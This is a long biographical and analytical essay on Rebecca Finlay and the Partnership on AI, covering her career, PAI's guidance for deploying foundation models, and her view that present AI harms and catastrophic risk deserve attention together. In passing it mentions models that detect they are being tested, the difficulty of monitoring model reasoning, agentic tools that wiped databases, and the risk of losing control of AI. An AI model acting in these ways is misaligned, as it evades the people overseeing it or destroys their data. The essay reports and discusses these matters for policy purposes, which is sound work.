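# Rebecca Finlay: appointment as chief executive of the Partnership on AI and views on AI risk

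## Finlay's work at CIFAR and appointment to lead the Partnership on AI

Rebecca Finlay is the chief executive of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations to work out how to build and use artificial intelligence responsibly. She has run it since February 2021, serving as acting executive director for the first eight months. Before that she was a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto organisation that funds international research programmes and leads Canada's national AI strategy.

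The post matters because PAI's partners include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF and the BBC. The chief executive cannot tell the partners what to do, but within a strategy that the board approves, she can steer which problems they discuss and what advice PAI publishes under its own name.

### The organisation

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced PAI on 28 September 2016. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016), published in Fortune, reported that PAI would do research and recommend good practice on matters such as fairness, privacy and the reliability of AI systems, and that it did not intend to lobby governments. Mustafa Suleyman of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, one of PAI's founders, presented it as a forum for open discussion. In *Announcing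 the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), he argued that AI could do so much good that the field needed new models of "open collaboration and accountability". Parloff noted that the founders were competing with one another in AI products, and suspected that PAI was also, at least in part, an effort to calm public fears about the technology.

Apple is not on that list of founders, but it was one of six companies whose multi-year grants first supported the Partnership on AI (PAI), according to the *Transparency and Governance* page on PAI's website. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects, even where a conclusion would reduce a founding company's profits.

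Membership has grown under Finlay. PAI had nearly 100 partners when she was appointed and 140 in 17 countries by November 2025, the latter figure coming from *Fostering a trustworthy AI*, a profile in McGill University's alumni magazine (Kertscher, 2025). Each for-profit partner makes a charitable contribution every year. Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (Partnership on AI, 2026). PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support that no donor may tie to a particular programme, which makes it harder for one company to buy a particular result. The rule does less to reduce PAI's dependence on companies as a group, since PAI would lose about half its income if they all left together. The digital rights group Access Now had already resigned in October 2020, having seen no change in the attitude of member companies.

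PAI publishes guidelines, frameworks and recommendations, but it cannot make its partners follow them. In *Sharing AI Mistakes*, a November 2024 interview for MIT Sloan Management Review, a host asked Finlay how PAI reaches companies with no inclination to behave well. She replied that PAI's work should never stand in the way of appropriate regulation, and that it was still valuable to help willing organisations "to know what 'good' looks like".

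### From cancer charities to CIFAR

Finlay studied history and political science at McGill, where her teachers included the philosophers Charles Taylor and James Tully. She told Kertscher that their courses helped prepare her for her present work. She went on to take a master's degree in social and political sciences at Cambridge. She first worked in business, including as a vice-president at Bank One International, where she handled marketing partnerships with financial institutions. She then moved to health charities, as group director of public affairs and cancer control for the Canadian Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute of Canada.

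Finlay was CIFAR's vice-president for engagement and public policy. In 2014 she founded what the institute called its knowledge mobilization practice, which put CIFAR's researchers in contact with experts from industry, civil society, healthcare and government so that research findings would reach people who could act on them. She also ran CIFAR's relations with governments in Canada and abroad, according to *Welcoming New PAI Board Members*, an early 2020 notice from the Partnership on AI.

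Canada's government launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in 2017 to invest in AI research and talent, and chose CIFAR to carry it out. Three national institutes started up as part of the strategy: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR works with them to recruit and keep leading researchers as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. There were more than 130 chairs by March 2025, according to CIFAR's *Looking ahead* (Brooks, 2025). A second phase added money for commercial uses and computing infrastructure, and a research programme on AI safety followed. *Evolving Canada’s AI strategy with CIFAR’s Elissa Strome*, a 2024 article from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, put the federal government's commitment to the strategy at over half a billion dollars across a decade.

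Finlay's documented role in CIFAR's AI strategy was limited to AI & Society, a programme she launched in 2017 to deal with the ethical, legal and political effects of the technology. Elissa Strome, whom BetaKit called the strategy's "mastermind", has been its executive director since 2018. Finlay also managed CIFAR's dealings with governments, so she very probably had some hand in the wider relationship with Ottawa. However, PAI's own biographies of her credit her only with AI & Society, although PAI has every reason to describe her work generously.

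The programme held meetings of Canadian and foreign specialists from different disciplines and passed reports of the discussions to policymakers and the public, according to its page, *AI & Society*. It was best known for its survey *Building an AI World*, which compared the AI strategies that national and regional governments had adopted. A second edition brought the comparison up to January 2020. Canada had been among the first countries to publish a national strategy, and the survey was a practical reference for officials drafting their own as other countries followed.

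CIFAR's archive page *AI and Society* lists AI Futures Policy Labs in Toronto, Edmonton and Montréal, which were workshops to get policy leaders thinking about what future AI would mean for their decisions. CIFAR, the French research agency CNRS and the British funder UK Research and Innovation also jointly funded international workshops on the social effects of AI. One CIFAR-led workshop examined how AI might shape children's development.

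None of this work was binding, and its effect on policy is hard to judge from a list of workshops and reports. But it was similar to PAI's work and involved many of the same kinds of participants, and Finlay had been doing it for about three years before she joined PAI's board. In 2019 she added CIFAR Solution Networks, which supported international teams for several years at a time to develop responsible approaches to particular uses of AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science elected her a Fellow the same year.

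### The succession from Terah Lyons

CIFAR was a PAI partner, so Finlay already knew the organisation when she joined its board in early 2020. Thore Graepel of DeepMind and Prem Natarajan of Amazon joined with her, taking over seats that their companies already held. In her statement on joining, Finlay said that AI could bring about positive social change, and that people therefore needed to "understand and address the possible risks it poses for society". She said this would take new ways of working across sectors, borders and disciplines. The statement was an early expression of a view she has held since, that dealing with the risks of AI starts with getting the right mix of people into the discussion.

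Terah Lyons, PAI's founding executive director, had led it since 2017. On 16 December 2020, she and board chair Eric Horvitz announced in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020) that she would leave on 31 January 2021 to pursue a new opportunity and attend to personal commitments. Horvitz was also Microsoft's chief scientific officer at the time of Finlay's appointment. The statement named Finlay acting executive director and promised a global search for a permanent one.

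Finlay took over in February 2021 and kept her seat on the board. In her first annual letter, dated 12 February and published in *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, Finlay (2021) wrote that what had persisted through the first year of the pandemic was "the critical need for community in our lives", a need that PAI had worked to meet in AI since its founding.

After a search, PAI announced on 26 October 2021 that Finlay, its acting director, would be its chief executive. Its press release is dated the next day. Horvitz told the partners in *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO* that the board's vote was unanimous. In support of her appointment, he cited her work at CIFAR on the AI & Society programme, with governments and on long-term funding partnerships, and her central role in the institute's plan for diversity, equity and inclusion. As acting director, he said, she had led a strategic planning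 process in which PAI consulted its partners, had focused the organisation on the programmes with the most impact, and had built good relations with the board, staff and partners.

In the press release from the Partnership on AI (PAI), Finlay praised PAI's "unique multistakeholder approach", in which companies, researchers and civil society all take part, as well suited to helping society "grapple with AI and its impact on people". She added that the work was becoming more crucial by the day. She did not name a particular danger or call for a particular rule.

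Horvitz wrote his letter as board chair to welcome a colleague the board had just chosen, so it should be read with the caution usually given to such letters. He mentioned no other candidate and no difficulty. PAI's tax filings give a less flattering picture of the organisation, though they are weak evidence of Finlay's own performance. *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page in ProPublica's database of non-profit tax returns, shows that PAI spent more than it took in every year from 2019 to 2023. The worst year was 2021, with revenue of $6.0 million and expenses of $8.5 million. Net assets fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023.

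Some of that was probably planned. PAI took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent $3.8 million, so it had early grant money to draw on. But the reserve had halved, and a new chief executive who wanted PAI to last had to find more income. In 2024 revenue rose to $9.0 million and PAI recorded a surplus of about $650,000, its first since 2018.

Since her appointment, Finlay has also sat on an OECD expert group on AI futures. In 2022 she joined the strategic advisory council of Ontario's information and privacy commissioner, according to *Rebecca Finlay*, a Constellation Research speaker biography. She was still chief executive of the Partnership on AI on 25 March 2026, when it announced that Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, would succeed Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair of its board, and she welcomed him to the role.

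### A job that changed after the appointment

In the 2024 interview, Finlay recalled that the companies were putting machine learning into search engines, maps and recommendation systems when they founded PAI. By 2024 its working groups were giving even more weight to newer systems. One of the field's two overlapping names for these is "foundation model", which means an AI model that a developer trains on a very large body of data and others can adapt to many uses. The same model may be used in a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for summarising medical notes. McKay's *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment* used the term in roughly this sense when reporting on PAI's 2023 advice to companies that release these models.

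A frontier model is a foundation model at or beyond the most advanced capabilities available at the time. When leading developers set up an industry forum in 2023, they measured "frontier" against the most advanced models then in existence, according to *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A model that counted as frontier that year would be far behind the frontier in 2026, so which models Finlay means by the term depends on when she was speaking.

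Present harms are damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions about loans or prisoners, faked videos, and jobs made worse by constant automated surveillance. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes very large or irreversible damage because people misuse it or lose control of it. In 2016 Parloff counted job losses as a rational fear and runaway machine intelligence as an irrational one, "or at least premature".

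When Finlay took over PAI, it focused mainly on present harms. Lyons and Horvitz listed five programmes in their farewell statement, four of which dealt with fairness and accountability, the documentation of machine-learning systems, labour, and media integrity. The fifth, Safety-Critical AI, came closest to addressing catastrophic risk because it included work on how to publish research responsibly. But its most visible product was a database of AI incidents, which covers only failures that have already happened.

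## Finlay's view of present harms and catastrophic risk

Finlay holds that governments should deal with present harms and catastrophic risk together, not as competing priorities. She put this most clearly in November 2023, after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She has said much more about present harms than about catastrophe, so part of the argument for her position must come from other sources.

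### The Bletchley roundtable

The UK AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, with 28 countries and the European Union attending. Much of the first day dealt with frontier models and their possible risks. Finlay chaired a roundtable on what national policymakers should do about the risks and opportunities of AI. In a Partnership on AI blog post soon afterwards, *UK AI Safety Summit*, she reported "a clear recognition that we needed to work against making binary choices". She meant choices between regulation and innovation, and between current and future harms. She wrote that governments have many ways to protect citizens, including laws.

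This is Finlay's report of what the participants agreed, but she plainly approved of it. In the same post, she promised that PAI would work on AI safety "today and tomorrow".

The official note of the discussion, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), has six points. Finlay wrote that she had set out six takeaways, and officials discussed the notes with each chair, so she probably contributed heavily to this one. Unlike Finlay's post, the note lists existing and emerging risks that governments should address, including misuse, wider harms to society and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee or stop an AI system. The note also gives examples of regulation that can encourage innovation: product safety laws, and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

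Neither text contains a rule for dividing money or attention between the two kinds of harm, and the participants would have struggled to agree on one. Those in the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could yet rule it out for future ones. They thought a pause in some frontier development might be suitable. Those discussing AI's effects on society instead used "existential" for the threat that known AI systems posed to democracy and human rights. A chair probably could not have got them all to agree on much more than a statement that both kinds of harm matter.

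### From human choices to shared safeguards

Finlay starts from the view that the effects of AI come from people's decisions. She told MIT Sloan Management Review in 2024 that the biggest misconception about AI is seeing it as a technical system "outside of humans and culture". She said AI is neither good nor bad, "but it's also not neutral", because it is a product of human choices. She made nearly the same point to Kertscher in November 2025, naming individuals, companies and governments as the ones making the choices.

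On Finlay's view, AI is not a neutral tool, so its builders share the blame for bad results. If it were neutral, most of the blame would fall on the user. A company that trains a hiring system on biased records, for instance, has made a harmful choice before any employer uses the system.

If harm comes from choices, then measures that constrain those choices, such as testing, disclosure and law, should help against more than one kind of harm. Finlay has not made this inference explicit. She came closest in the 2024 interview, where she said of responsibility and innovation that "it's not a trade-off". Her remark covers regulation and innovation, the first of the two pairs she discussed after Bletchley. It would be natural to extend it to current and future harms, but she did not do so there.

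*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) provides decent evidence for the inferred step. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped draw up this agenda, including Finlay, who took part in an individual capacity and does not necessarily agree with every line. The same methods appear under quite different dangers. Developers can filter training data to keep out both material useful for building weapons and images of child abuse. Shared incident reporting appears under both cyberattacks and harm to users' mental health. Agreed risk thresholds and secure facilities for outside testers apply to every area on the list.

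Research on present harms and research on catastrophic risk overlap only partly, though. For loss of control, the priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to keep a model's written reasoning accurate enough for people to monitor. Neither would do much to help someone who was refused a loan by a biased system, so research on loss of control needs separate funding.

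The premise about choices is also less useful as a guide to loss of control than to bias. The fear is that a system will act in ways its builders neither chose nor foresaw. Finlay could reply that they still chose to build and release it. That is true, but it means the important decision comes before anyone has seen any harm.

### The risks Finlay names

Finlay told Kertscher that biased data is a risk "we always need to think about", because the data a developer uses affects how well the system works. She also said that PAI's framework for AI-generated images, audio and video was not "a silver bullet" for deepfakes or misinformation.

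Asked by MIT Sloan Management Review when there is too much AI, Finlay said it is when people defer to AI systems or trust them too much, as they tend to with anything that comes through a computer. This is perhaps the most useful item on her list, because it applies to both present harms and catastrophic risk. A doctor may accept a wrong summary of a patient's notes, and a developer may accept one AI system's report that another is safe. Casper and Mindermann warn that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify the result. Finlay was talking about people in general and did not apply the point to AI laboratories herself.

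Finlay turned her attention to AI agents in 2025. The Partnership on AI's *True Innovation Requires Responsibility* (2025) made them a priority for the year and described them as systems that act for a user with some autonomy. A later Partnership post, *Agents of Change*, is written in the first person, evidently by Finlay. It says that a faulty chatbot gives a customer the wrong restaurants, but a faulty agent may damage a restaurant's profits or unlawfully release personal information, and that the stakes are higher still in banking and health care. In November 2025 she gave Kertscher the example of an assistant that books doctor's appointments and so may need access to a person's health information.

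When it set out its governance priorities for 2026, the Partnership on AI pointed to problems of this kind that had already occurred: AI therapists had operated without guardrails in 2025, private conversations had become public, and agentic tools had twice wiped entire databases.

All of these are present harms or close to it. Finlay gives no probability or date for an AI catastrophe in the interviews, posts and articles cited here. The sources consulted also do not show that she signed either of the two best-known public warnings of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Eric Horvitz, who chaired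 PAI's board when it appointed Finlay, and PAI's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman both signed the second. Her opinion cannot be inferred from their signatures or from the lack of hers.

Finlay also gave two interviews to the London Futurists podcast, in October 2023 and February 2025. The hosts wrote the published descriptions, which should not be taken as her views. In the description of the first, *How to make AI safe*, they supposed that she was "no doubt hoping" PAI's guidelines would become the basis for the industry's global self-regulation. This fits poorly with her insistence a year later that PAI's work must not get in the way of regulation. For the second, *PAI at Paris*, the hosts' suggested reading included a remark about moving on from "science fiction" and an international report on AI safety, which does not show where she stood between the two.

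### Jobs and the rejection of inevitability

Finlay's most detailed argument is about work. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that jobs were the one part of the AI debate with an "air of inevitability", as though the robots were coming and the only thing left to discuss was a universal basic income. She said PAI rejected this view, and that firms, employers, labour organisations and policymakers could choose to develop AI that makes workers more capable and could give workers a say in its design.

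PAI's *Drawing From Worker Insights to Chart a Better Path for Workplace AI*, published in October 2022, presented a study in which American warehouse workers, Indian customer service agents and data labelers in sub-Saharan Africa described their experience of AI in journals and interviews. One of its five themes was that decisions by executives and managers shape how AI affects workers, for better or worse. Workers themselves rarely had any direct influence. Summarizing PAI's work with workers, Finlay said that they valued AI when it let them be more creative or make more decisions, and disliked it when it pushed them into repetitive tasks or monitored them.

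The participants' accounts are reasonable support for the claim that choices matter, since the participants live with the results. The accounts cannot show how common each experience is, and they provide little information about people who lost their jobs to AI, because the participants described AI at work.

In June 2023 PAI published its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, a practical tool based on its research. An organisation checks a particular AI system against lists of "signals of opportunity" and "signals of risk", then turns to recommended practices for organisations of its kind. PAI's *Learn About the Guidelines* describes the harms that the tool is meant to address. Workers may end up competing for deskilled jobs at lower wages. Algorithms may take over the most satisfying tasks and leave people with the tedious ones. Unemployment may rise sharply while people start again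 at the bottom of new fields, even if mass unemployment never becomes permanent.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) warns that the tool's signals are early indicators, not guarantees, because much depends on things that AI developers do not control. It describes the presence of some risk signals as necessary but not sufficient for harm. "Necessary" seems too strong, because it implies that a system with none of the listed signals cannot reduce shared prosperity, and no checklist can establish that. The popular advice to build AI that complements workers instead of replacing them is also difficult to apply. A PAI staff member, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, acknowledged that robust methods for telling the two apart are hard to find.

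The larger problem is employers' motives. One of the hosts in the 2024 interview described an executive who expects AI to raise productivity by 12% and therefore plans to need 12% fewer people. Finlay advised employers to run pilots and listen to staff, partly because many AI systems fail when a company has not thought through how they will fit into its work. This is a good argument while the systems are unreliable. But a company whose AI works well without the staff's help has less reason to consult them, and it may lose ground to competitors if it keeps them on. The Partnership on AI itself observed that many workers lacked the power to demand changes and that policy on the subject was largely absent around the world. Finlay is right that job losses are not inevitable, but voluntary guidelines do little to change who decides, so her support for regulation matters more here than the guidelines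 do.

In July 2026, Finlay was still arguing that AI's course is not inevitable. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she noted rising public anxiety about work and wrote that "we still have time to shape" AI, though she did not say how much.

### The case for choosing

One objection is that money and attention are limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, argued that policymakers and researchers with shrinking resources should spend most of their effort on urgent harms and leave existential risk for later. Part of its argument is out of date. It relied on AI agents being nowhere near able to do AI research, but by July 2026 Casper and Mindermann were reporting that developers used AI to automate major parts of their own safety work. The point about limited resources does not depend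 on that forecast.

British ministers faced a version of this problem in October 2026. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government wanted to lead on AI regulation but was still working out which risks to target and how far the rules should go. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Parliamentary time is scarce, and the advice to avoid binary choices does little to help a minister decide what to put in a bill.

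When the Partnership on AI (PAI) presented its 2022 study of workers, it wrote that speculation about the far future often overshadowed AI's real effects on them. The remark was PAI's, not Finlay's, and concerned the debate about jobs rather than extinction. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that present harms and catastrophic risk never compete for attention.

The next summits give Finlay some support. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* complained that the 2024 Seoul summit had dealt with safety to the exclusion of almost everything else, and welcomed the change at Paris in February 2025. But according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, speakers at Paris dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and discussion of current harms was muted too. The summit's final statement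 gave priority to making innovation thrive. One summit proves little, but it suggests that present harms and catastrophic risk can lose attention at the same time.

People who put extinction first have a different complaint, that some mistakes allow no second attempt. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, said in September 2026 that he now saw a meaningful risk that people would very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and irreversible results. "Most people could die," he warned, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). If he is right, a society that relies on learning from AI failures may not survive the worst of them. This is awkward for Finlay, who has long promoted incident reporting as a way for everyone to learn.

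The best available reply comes from *Agents of Change*, which describes PAI's work on detecting failures in AI agents in real time. An operator who catches an agent going wrong can stop it before it does damage, so some learning can happen without a disaster. PAI's guidance for model developers also begins before release. These measures only partly answer the objection, because monitoring works only if the operator notices the failure in time and can still intervene, and loss of control is by definition the case where intervention fails.

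By contrast, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue for concentrating on concrete harms and on who answers for them. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they accept that work on present harms and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of saving a future that would contain a trillion people. Its expected value is 0.01 × 1 trillion, or 10 billion lives, which is more than everyone now alive. That outweighs any present harm, so a government that reasons this way will never get round to fixing biased welfare systems. Müller and Spielkamp add that the 1% is a personal judgement about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a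 coin toss.

The argument works well against longtermism but less well against Christiano, whose warning is about people alive today. For illustration, a 1% chance of an event that kills five billion of them comes to 50 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. One may doubt the 1% figure, but that doubt does not make the correct probability zero.

Müller and Spielkamp also offer an argument that Finlay could use. Human rights violations may weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate against a catastrophic threat. If so, work on present harms also helps address future ones. They consider this plausible but say that it needs research.

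Few people on either side want to ignore the other's concerns. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address harms that people were already suffering. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, took the danger of catastrophe seriously and argued for discussing present harms as well. The disagreement is over how much attention each should get. Finlay has not said how she would weigh them, which probably helps her keep both camps in the same organisation.

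### A hard case from 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, illustrates both the usefulness and the limits of Finlay's position, though she did not apply it to this case herself. Anthropic had already reported that in 2025 attackers used one of its models for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. Mythos Preview then proved much more capable at such work. Casper and Mindermann reported that by July 2026 new AI capabilities had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Scientists broadly expected abilities at the level of Mythos to spread and to disrupt computer security within months, in some cases through open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

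Finlay's approach works well for both present and future harms. Harder tests of what models can do, faster software repairs and shared reports of attacks would protect a hospital from extortion this year and a power grid from a worse attack later, so there is little to gain from asking which harm should take priority.

Regulation and innovation are harder to reconcile. The skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find and fix it, so a rule that holds back a model with this skill delays attackers and defenders alike. The 2025 attacks were the kind of incident others are supposed to learn from, yet more capable models followed. Once a comparable model is available to download, nobody can recall it, as participants in another Bletchley roundtable pointed out in 2023. No single operator can monitor every copy for failures either.

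Casper and Mindermann respond by giving more weight to what they call societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for misuse that prevention fails to stop. This fits Finlay's view, since well-maintained software helps protect against both petty criminals and catastrophes. But the developer of a dangerous model still faces a binary choice about whether to publish its parameters, and has to make it before there is any incident to learn from.

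## Responsible deployment, disclosure and open models

Responsible deployment, as Finlay uses the term, requires a company to look for risks, add safeguards and disclose what it has done at every stage of a model's life, from early research to monitoring after release. She told MIT Sloan Management Review in November 2024 that PAI had identified "22 places" where this should happen, and compared the result to the disclosures financial firms have to make. The 22 places come from guidance PAI published in 2023. PAI and the people it consulted produced the guidance, though Finlay argued for it in public.

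### PAI's guidance for model developers

PAI released *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in London on 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley summit, and invited comments until January. In the Partnership on AI (2023) announcement, Finlay said there was "an urgent need for expert consensus" on making foundation models safe and called the guidance "the kind of collectively built guardrails the AI field desperately needs".

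More than 40 institutions took part. PAI's steering committee on safety began discussing the subject in 2022, and a working group of 15 people joined in the drafting over the summer of 2023 under Madhulika Srikumar, who led PAI's work on AI safety. Eight of the 15 worked for companies that develop AI: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five came from research and policy organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and two from PAI itself. Because so many of the group worked for developers, the advice is probably practical, but it is also less likely to include measures that those developers would have found very burdensome.

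A developer using the guidance answers two main questions on PAI's website. The first is how capable the model is. The lowest tier covers models for one narrow task, such as generating music. The middle tier covers chatbots, code generators, voice imitation and some scientific models. The top tier is for frontier models, and a model may belong there if it is well ahead of the state of the art, uses far more computing power than standard, shows unusual self-learning, or can take actions in the real world. A developer who is unsure should choose the higher tier.

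The second question is how the developer will release the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an openly released model, while customers can use a restricted one only through a service the developer controls. PAI has separate categories for models that stay inside a company and for limited research releases.

The answers determine which of the 22 guidelines are listed. Five concern research and development, six the period before release, and four the period after it. The other seven apply throughout and deal with effects on society, such as the pay of data workers, energy use and severe risks to jobs. Most guidelines have "baseline" practices, which PAI considers the minimum, and "recommended" ones that go further. PAI included both known risks, such as discrimination, and speculative ones, in keeping with Finlay's refusal to choose between current and future harms.

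PAI does not rank the 22, so a developer has to decide what to give up when they conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which better privacy made a model less fair, or better safety made it less accurate, and notes that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs.

The tiers also have a weakness, which is that "frontier" is a relative term, so a model can leave the top tier without becoming less capable. A model that can help an amateur attack a hospital's computers might be overtaken by rivals within a year. Its developer could then reasonably place it in the middle tier, where PAI does offer a route to open release. Hospitals may have improved their defences by then, but PAI's criteria do not test for that. Conversely, the criterion about real-world actions, taken literally, would put many ordinary AI agents in the top tier.

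PAI expanded the guidance in 2024, after commenters on the first version said that responsibility should not rest on developers alone. It held a workshop with the software-hosting company GitHub in April. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) then divided 15 measures among developers, people who adapt models, services that host them and companies that build applications, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. In November PAI published checklists for three situations and presented them in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* as lessons for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

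### The same advice applied to two models

The table summarises the main duties in the Partnership on AI checklists for two hypothetical companies. The first has built a frontier model and sells access through its own service, and the second has built a general-purpose chatbot model and wants to publish its parameters.

| Stage | Frontier model, restricted release | General-purpose model, open release |
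|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecast the model's abilities, begin with smaller versions, and write a "pre-systems card" describing the planned tests and safeguards | Screen the training data for child abuse images, personal information and other harmful material |
| Before release | Give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test the model, and commission independent experts to attack it | Test whether others could retrain the model for harmful purposes, and consider a stricter standard than for a closed model |
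| At release | Verify who the customers are, limit their use and filter content | Provide documentation and safety tools, consider a licence that bans harmful uses, and consider releasing in stages |
| After release | Monitor use continuously and notify regulators of critical incidents | Watch public forums and user reports, while hosting services and application developers monitor the use they can see |
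| If the model proves dangerous | Restrict, suspend or retire it | Stop hosting or supporting it, though existing copies will remain |

Suppose a criminal uses each model to write fraudulent messages. The first company can see the requests on its own servers. It can close the account, tighten the filters for every customer and, if that fails, withdraw the model. The second company may never find out, because the criminal can download the model, retrain it to remove the safeguards and run it on a private computer. A hosting service can delete a modified copy that someone reports, but it can't delete the copy on the criminal's computer.

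PAI gives the developer of an open model a leading role in 12 of the 15 measures. The other three are moderating hosted models, adding safeguards for particular applications, and penalising users who break the rules. Hosting services and application developers therefore do most of the enforcement, but only on their own services. PAI encourages research into safeguards that are hard to remove, including models that stop working when someone tampers with them, but says this research is at an early stage.

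The Partnership on AI gives no list of practices for the open release of a frontier model, and none of the three 2024 checklists covers this case. It advises developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they are confident in how they manage the risks. Open release may become viable later "if adequate safeguards are demonstrated".

PAI's advice to wait is sensible because a developer can release a restricted model openly later but cannot undo an open release. But PAI does not specify what evidence would be adequate or who should judge it, so a developer can run a short restricted trial of a frontier model, declare itself satisfied and claim to have followed the advice when it publishes the model. Staging also fails if someone steals the parameters during the restricted period, a risk PAI acknowledges.

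### The open and closed dispute as a "distraction"

Finlay (2024) published *AI Ph.D.s are flocking to Big Tech*, an opinion article in Fortune, on 28 March, five months after the guidance came out. In it, she called the debate over whether open or closed models are safer or better "a distraction". She wanted people to talk about open science, transparency and equity instead.

Her argument about open science concerns research more than products. She wrote that ChatGPT would not have been possible if researchers had not openly published their work on transformers, the design it relies on. She worried that more than twice as many new AI PhDs took jobs in industry as in academia in 2021, and she wanted strong public funding and open publication of peer-reviewed research. Her argument does not imply a position on whether a particular company should publish a particular model.

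To Finlay, transparency meant timely disclosure, clear communication with the people who need the information, and explicit standards for documentation. She considered it essential to accountability, though perhaps not an end in itself. Equity, in her view, meant that the communities AI harms most should be able to take part in building and evaluating it. She agreed that open models lower the cost of entry, but said people also need skills and protection for their data and privacy.

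Her most useful point is that "open doesn't mean transparent". Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run, test and change the model, but the parameters are numbers, and people can't directly read from them where the training data came from, who labelled it, what the labellers earned, or which of the developer's safety tests the model failed. A company could publish all of that while keeping its model closed. Open models also vary a good deal in how open they are. Srikumar and colleagues considered OLMo, from the research institute AI2, more open than Meta's Llama 3 because AI2 released more components and restricted their use less.

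Later scores support Finlay's view that publishing open models does not by itself make a developer transparent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford, grades developers out of 100 on what they disclose about training data, computing power, deployment and effects. Meta, IBM and the French developer Mistral have all published open models, but their scores differ widely. According to Shadow AI Watch, Meta fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM scored 95.

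The choice between open and closed release can still matter. Suppose people exploit the same flaw in two models at the same steady rate. One developer repairs its restricted model after a month. The other publishes a repaired version, but people who want the flaw keep using the old copies for two years. The open release then leads to 24 times as much harm, however good the documentation was.

This comparison leaves out the benefits of open models. Outside researchers can study an open model more thoroughly and may find the flaw sooner, and Srikumar and colleagues point out that in some areas open models might improve defences enough to outweigh the risks. Such benefits can justify releasing many models, but a developer still has to weigh them against being unable to recall the model. For a very capable model, that makes the release decision one of the most important its developer will take.

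Finlay is unlikely to have meant that the type of release never matters, since PAI's own guidance treats it as one of its two main questions. She was probably objecting to a general contest between two business models, each promoted as the safe one, which is a fair complaint. But "distraction" is too strong a word for the decision about how to release a frontier model, where PAI recommends starting with restricted access.

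In the November 2024 interview she was less dismissive. She mentioned the US government's interest in the marginal risks of open models, meaning the risks they add to existing ones, but she was more interested in "a culture of open sharing".

### Sharing mistakes

Finlay argues for disclosing failures on the grounds that other industries became safer by doing so. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that a culture of safety requires a culture of transparency, and pointed to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. PAI was the database's founding partner. Its founder began work in late 2018, using aviation and nuclear power as models because both systematically record their failures. AI companies had no such shared record and were repeating one another's mistakes.

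A company that admits a mistake faces lawsuits or loses customers, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors. Each company would gain if all of them reported their mistakes, but each has a reason to stay quiet. Finlay said that companies feel alone as they try to work out the risks. A forum like PAI may make them more willing to talk, but it does little to protect them from lawsuits. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report for PAI, Pratt and Tanjaya listed misaligned incentives among the main obstacles and suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting where companies' interests conflict with the public's.

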